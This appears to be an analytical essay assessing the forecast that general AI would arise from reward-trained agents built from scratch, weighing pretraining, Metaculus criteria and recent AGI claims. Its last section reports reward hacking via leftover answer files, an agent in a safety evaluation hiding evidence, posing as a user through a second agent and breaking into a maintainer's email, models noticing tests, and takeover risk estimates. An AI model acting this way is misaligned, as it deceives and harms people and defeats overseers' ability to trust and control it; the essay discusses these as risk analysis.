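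People who held the older view could reply that they never considered training from scratch essential. OpenAI complained about agents' random twitching on the day it launched Universe, and *Reward is enough* allowed for inborn knowledge. Researchers in the 2010s had little choice but to start from random weights, because there was no large pretrained model to build an agent on. On this account, they really believed that reward and rich environments would produce general intelligence.

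This is a good defence of the researchers, but the forecast was still wrong. Even the milder belief was wrong about where breadth would come from, because most of it came from predicting text, and practice in environments came later. GPT-3 would still have surprised someone who had dropped the words "from scratch" from the forecast in 2016.

### Verdict two: it was half right

In 2022, giving the forecast half credit would have seemed generous. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, safety researchers in the 2010s had argued over three designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further human help, a "genie" (unrelated to DeepMind's Genie) that carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an "oracle" that only answers questions. In September 2022, a researcher writing as janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models like GPT were none of these.

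In "Simulators", janus argues that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator. It continues a conversation with a doctor as the doctor would, and a villain's speech as the villain would. The characters may have goals, but the model doesn't pursue any single goal through all of them. janus also complains that researchers had thought a great deal about where reinforcement learning leads if pushed to its limit, but very little about where prediction leads.

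Developers trained the simulators with reward on long tasks, and the resulting systems behave much more like the agents discussed in the older debate. Researchers who expected reward to matter deserve some credit, especially as many people thought in 2022 that scale alone might be enough. If general AI had arrived as a pure simulator, the forecast would also have been wrong about reward, practice and probably goals.

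A forecast can earn "half right" too easily. If a claim scores one point for being right, half a point for being half right or undecided, and nothing for being wrong, the forecast gets 2 out of 5. Splitting the claim about long-term goals into two, one about having goals and one about working over many steps, raises the score to 3 out of 6, or from 40% to 50%, even though nothing in the world has changed.

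A popular way to make the verdict more precise is to say that the agent survived by absorbing pretraining. This is worth testing, because it could be the sort of statement that fits any result. At least three outcomes would have counted against it:

- Models trained only to predict text might have become the best agents, with nothing more than a good prompt.
- Models might have stayed question-answerers, with people carrying out every step themselves.
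- Agents trained from scratch might have won, in which case they would have had no need of pretraining.

None of these has happened so far, so the statement has some content. The evidence against the first is fairly good. In 2025, Gemini models without game training failed nearly all of SIMA 2's tasks, and R1-Zero improved greatly with RL. General models have since become much better at Minecraft, but their developers also train them with reward on other kinds of task, so these models don't show what prediction alone can do.

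It would be just as true, though, to say that pretrained models absorbed RL. The network design and most of the knowledge in today's agents come from language modelling, and SIMA 2 even writes its key presses as text. A pretrained model without RL is still broad, though unreliable. RL depends more heavily on pretraining, because without it all sixteen of R1-Zero's attempts at each question would fail, leaving no successes to reward.

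Someone who cares more about how the finished system behaves than how it was built could argue the opposite, that RL absorbed pretraining. The system has a task, an environment and a record of successes and failures, which is how RL researchers described an agent long before GPT. Both views describe the same training, so no experiment could favour one over the other, and choosing between them mostly decides which group of researchers gets the credit. It is more useful to say what each stage contributes, because experiments can test the claim that pretraining makes some early attempts succeed and RL makes success more frequent.

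### Verdict three: it is too early to say

The forecast was about the first general AI, and people disagree about whether that exists yet. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two statements from September. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test. The society compared Astra with tests proposed since Turing's and concluded that the field has no generally accepted test.

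Anyone who agrees with Huang and Brockman has to score the from-scratch forecast as wrong, because Astra is a pretrained model. The forecast is undecided only for people who think something important is still missing.

They can point to the models' weakness at learning from experience. Epoch AI had several models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game, up to 30 times each. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, encouraged them to take notes, and told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. People may also need dozens of games to master it, but they do get better. Astra, which wasn't one of these three models, did learn the small games of ARC-AGI-3 as it played, so the weakness may be temporary.

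Part of the older research programme also survives. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) notes that world models go back decades in RL research, and Google called the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". In TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, the columnist Eric Hal Schwartz was sceptical, because making a convincing world is a long way from human-level intelligence. Even if Google is right, this would support only the part of the forecast about simulated practice. Google's own game agent, SIMA 2, starts from Gemini rather than being trained from scratch.

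A forecast without a deadline can always be too early to judge. If no agent trained from scratch is general by 2030, its defenders can wait for 2040. One remedy is to ask how much the evidence so far should have moved someone. Suppose a forecaster started at 70%. Suppose they also thought that, if such agents were going to win, there was an 80% chance that one would rival language models in breadth by 2026, and that otherwise the chance was only 5%. No such agent has appeared. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

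(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.425 ≈ 33%

The inputs are made up, and someone who never expected results by 2026 would revise their estimate much less. But that person would have to explain why they had expected language models to get this far first.

FutureSearch's median date for Ineffable Intelligence's first public result is February 2028. In a 2026 listing, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 for the first general AI. If both are about right, a company that trains agents from scratch would have less than three years to get from its first result to general AI, while competing with developers who already have broad systems. That is possible, but it isn't what one would naturally expect.

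It is too early to give the forecast a final score, but that is a poor reason to keep its old probability unchanged. The best provisional verdict is that the forecast as a whole has failed, though it deserves real credit for expecting agents and the use of reward.

### Twenty-four rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

One well-known definition of general AI reflects the older expectation. Anthony (2020) posed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to Metaculus users in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. To count as "weakly general", a single system must meet four criteria. One is a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Another is to do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A third is to learn the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen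 and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

RL researchers knew Montezuma's Revenge as a game their agents failed at. The player scores nothing until collecting the first key, which requires climbing ladders, crossing a gap and avoiding a skull. An agent that moves at random almost never reaches it. The 100-hour limit makes the test harder, because it allows only 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while the agents that generated Gato's Atari training data had trained for 200 million steps on each game.

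The SAT criterion also fits an earlier kind of system, whose developers chose training data item by item. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, though other mathematics problems are fine. Those developers could easily have kept to that limit, but a model pretrained on the web has probably processed far more than ten exams, and nobody outside the company that trained it can check.

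Blockchain News reported that by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four criteria met, with only the Atari game left. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57, the DeepMind agent that beat a human baseline on 57 Atari games. That seems too generous, since neither system could both play Atari and hold a conversation. The question requires a single system because separate specialists don't amount to a general AI.

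Metaculus still listed the question as open in 2026, with a median estimate of 3 September 2027, and doesn't appear to have resolved it since. The estimate had barely changed since October 2025, when it was 17 October 2027. Over the same period, the median for Metaculus's more demanding question about general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. One likely explanation is that forecasters had become more optimistic about AI in general but were still waiting for somebody to pass the Atari test.

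The ability may already exist without having been demonstrated. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes a run in which Astra finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game, without a walkthrough. That makes success at Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional game from the 1980s, plausible. The Portal run doesn't establish it, though, because Montezuma's Revenge depends on well-timed jumps and a model's speed could matter.

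The Metaculus (2023) question resolves after a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The official date would be the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so the date for the first weakly general AI could turn out to have already passed.

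*Atari early* (Grace, 2020) dealt with a similar problem in a survey of AI researchers. The survey asked when it would be "feasible" to beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so nobody had to run the exact test, but this left more room for argument. After Agent57, Grace thought the prediction had probably come true, but still had to consider whether the human baseline was as good as a professional tester and what counted as game-specific knowledge.

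Some forecasters have reasonably defended the Atari criterion as the part of the Metaculus question that keeps it close to a test of general AI. A model can pass the Turing test and the SAT with knowledge from text, and results from Epoch AI's card game suggest that a fluent model may still be bad at learning from play. But one old game is a crude test of that ability, and a language model might know its rooms from walkthroughs. The fact that the question is still open is therefore weak evidence that general AI hasn't arrived.

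### Which arguments about risk still apply?

Many arguments about the dangers of AI used an RL agent as their example. Some depended on the agent being trained from scratch, and those arguments are now weaker.

One such argument is that an agent trained from scratch wouldn't know what people care about. If a cleaning robot learns only from a reward for tidy floors, it doesn't learn that people mind a broken vase, so its designers have to think of every such case in advance. A pretrained model can explain why people mind. It may not act on that knowledge, but its designers no longer have to put all of human common sense into the reward.

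Exploration is another example. DQN's first moves were entirely random, which is harmless in Breakout but dangerous for a robot in a kitchen. A robot policy that starts from a pretrained model and human demonstrations usually begins with sensible movements. Its reasoning may also be easier to monitor, because a language model can write out its plans in words, while an agent from XLand has no language. This advantage could shrink with more RL. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and Astra kept its notes on ARC-AGI-3 in its own shorthand.

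The argument that agents will learn to cheat depends only on how they are rewarded, so it applies whether or not the network began with random weights. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. Three write the missing function properly, and one recovers the deleted answer from a leftover file. All four pass the tests and get a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage of about 1.7, and training makes the cheating more likely along with the honest work.

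Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this concern central to a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports for Forbes Australia that Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and as they become more capable they are learning to game the grading.

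Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to make the request seem reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

An agent trained from scratch in XLand could not have done this, because it requires knowing how software projects work and what makes people give in, which a model learns from human text. Pretraining thus weakens the argument that an agent won't understand us, but strengthens the argument that it could manipulate us. A model that has learned from thousands of descriptions of AI tests can also recognize one more easily. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes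 Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

It is unclear which stage of training caused the GitHub episode. RL may have taught the agent to get past any obstacle to a high score. Or, as "Simulators" would suggest, the model may have adopted the character of a hacker, which it knew well from its training text. Better grading would help with the first problem, but the second would require developers to control which character the model adopts. A researcher who thinks only in terms of reward could miss the second problem.

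Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements about very capable systems, regardless of how developers train them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems make the important decisions and people can no longer stop them. His figure for the next year alone is about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A reader can doubt these numbers and still accept the mechanism, since Cursor caught its own model exploiting leftover files during training.

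Some arguments still depend on a new kind of agent, such as the brain-like one that Steven Byrnes expects. The success of pretrained models makes it less likely that such an agent will arrive first, but it is little evidence of how dangerous one would be.

The practical question for today's hybrids is how long developers can keep improving the reward. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
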